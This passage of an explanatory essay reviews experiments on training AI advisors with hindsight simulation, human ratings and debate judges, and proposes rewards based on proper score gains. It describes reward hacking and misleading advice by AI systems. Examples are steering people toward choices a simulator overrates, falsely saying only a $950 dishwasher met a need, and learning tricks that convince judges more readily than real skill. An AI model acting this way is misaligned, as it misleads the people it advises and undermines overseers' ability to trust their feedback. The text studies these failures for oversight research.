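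An advisor can also exploit a wrong simulation without changing it, because its advice affects which purchase gets simulated. Suppose the simulator gives the dressing an 80% chance of working, while the advisor has good evidence that the chance is only 30%. On the earlier figures, a purchase gains $40,000 if the dressing works and loses $60,000 if it doesn't. The simulated purchase therefore gains $20,000 on average, while the advisor's evidence implies that a real one would lose $30,000 on average. The advisor still earns more reward by persuading the manager to buy. Hindsight removes the reward for making a choice look better than its simulated result, but the advisor can still gain reward by steering people toward choices that the simulator overrates.

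Using the advisor's own model as the simulator makes this kind of conflict less likely, since the two share most of their beliefs, but it also means they share mistakes. If the advisor wrongly believes that the dressing works, the simulation will probably show it working, and the manager will give a good rating based on an outcome that would never happen.

The evaluator also sees the outcome of only one choice. In one failure Liang and colleagues describe, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, one for $950 and one for $770. A chatbot trained with hindsight told her that only the $950 model met her requirement. She bought it and it had adjustable racks, so she had no reason to complain about the simulated outcome. Her true utility was 770/950, or 0.81, when it could have been 1. The researchers also tested a version that shows the customer the details of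 every option, which would have exposed the omission. Outside a simulation, nobody can show the manager how all the dressings she didn't buy would have performed.

### Harder training and the reward nobody tested

More optimisation tended to widen the gap between the advisor's reward and the value of its advice. Choosing among a dozen replies lowered the political chatbots' accuracy by about two points, while training against an unchanging judge eventually reversed part of the maths advisor's progress. Those tasks are too different to compare directly, but the two training methods in the shopping experiments are more comparable. Training on a fixed set of comparisons lowered true utility to −0.51, and training in which the chatbot kept producing new replies for a reward model to score lowered it to −0.71. Customers' ratings were almost the same under both methods, at 0.95 and 0.97.

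A wider range of questions may not protect the judge. Kenton and colleagues repeated their maths training with a fifth of the problems and found that the advisor's tricks for convincing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. A tactic that the medical advisor learned on wound dressings might therefore work just as well on drugs or surgical equipment.

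In all these experiments, the main rewards depended on what the judge believed or how satisfied she was. None of them trained an advisor on a proper score gain for a human judge. The nearest attempt is a side experiment in the debate study, in which Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, using the correct answers to reward it when the judge reached the right verdict. A good critique could defend a correct solution or expose a wrong one. This is close to a score gain, because subtracting the score the judge had before seeing the critique wouldn't change which critique earned the most. But the judge was a model, and the reward was the share of its verdicts that were right, which is a linear score rather than a proper one.

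The critic improved only slowly. The same model learned to classify the solutions well when its reward depended on its own verdict, so it didn't lack the ability. The researchers suspect that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from or too hard to change. Either problem could also arise with human judges, whose verdicts cost far more to collect.

In the political experiments, a reward model trained on tens of thousands of human conversations could score new replies without asking anyone. Researchers could use the same approach for factual questions with known answers. They would collect similar conversations, record each person's probability before and after, and train a reward model to predict the gain in log score. An advisor might still exploit weaknesses in this model, but researchers could check the model's choices against the answers.
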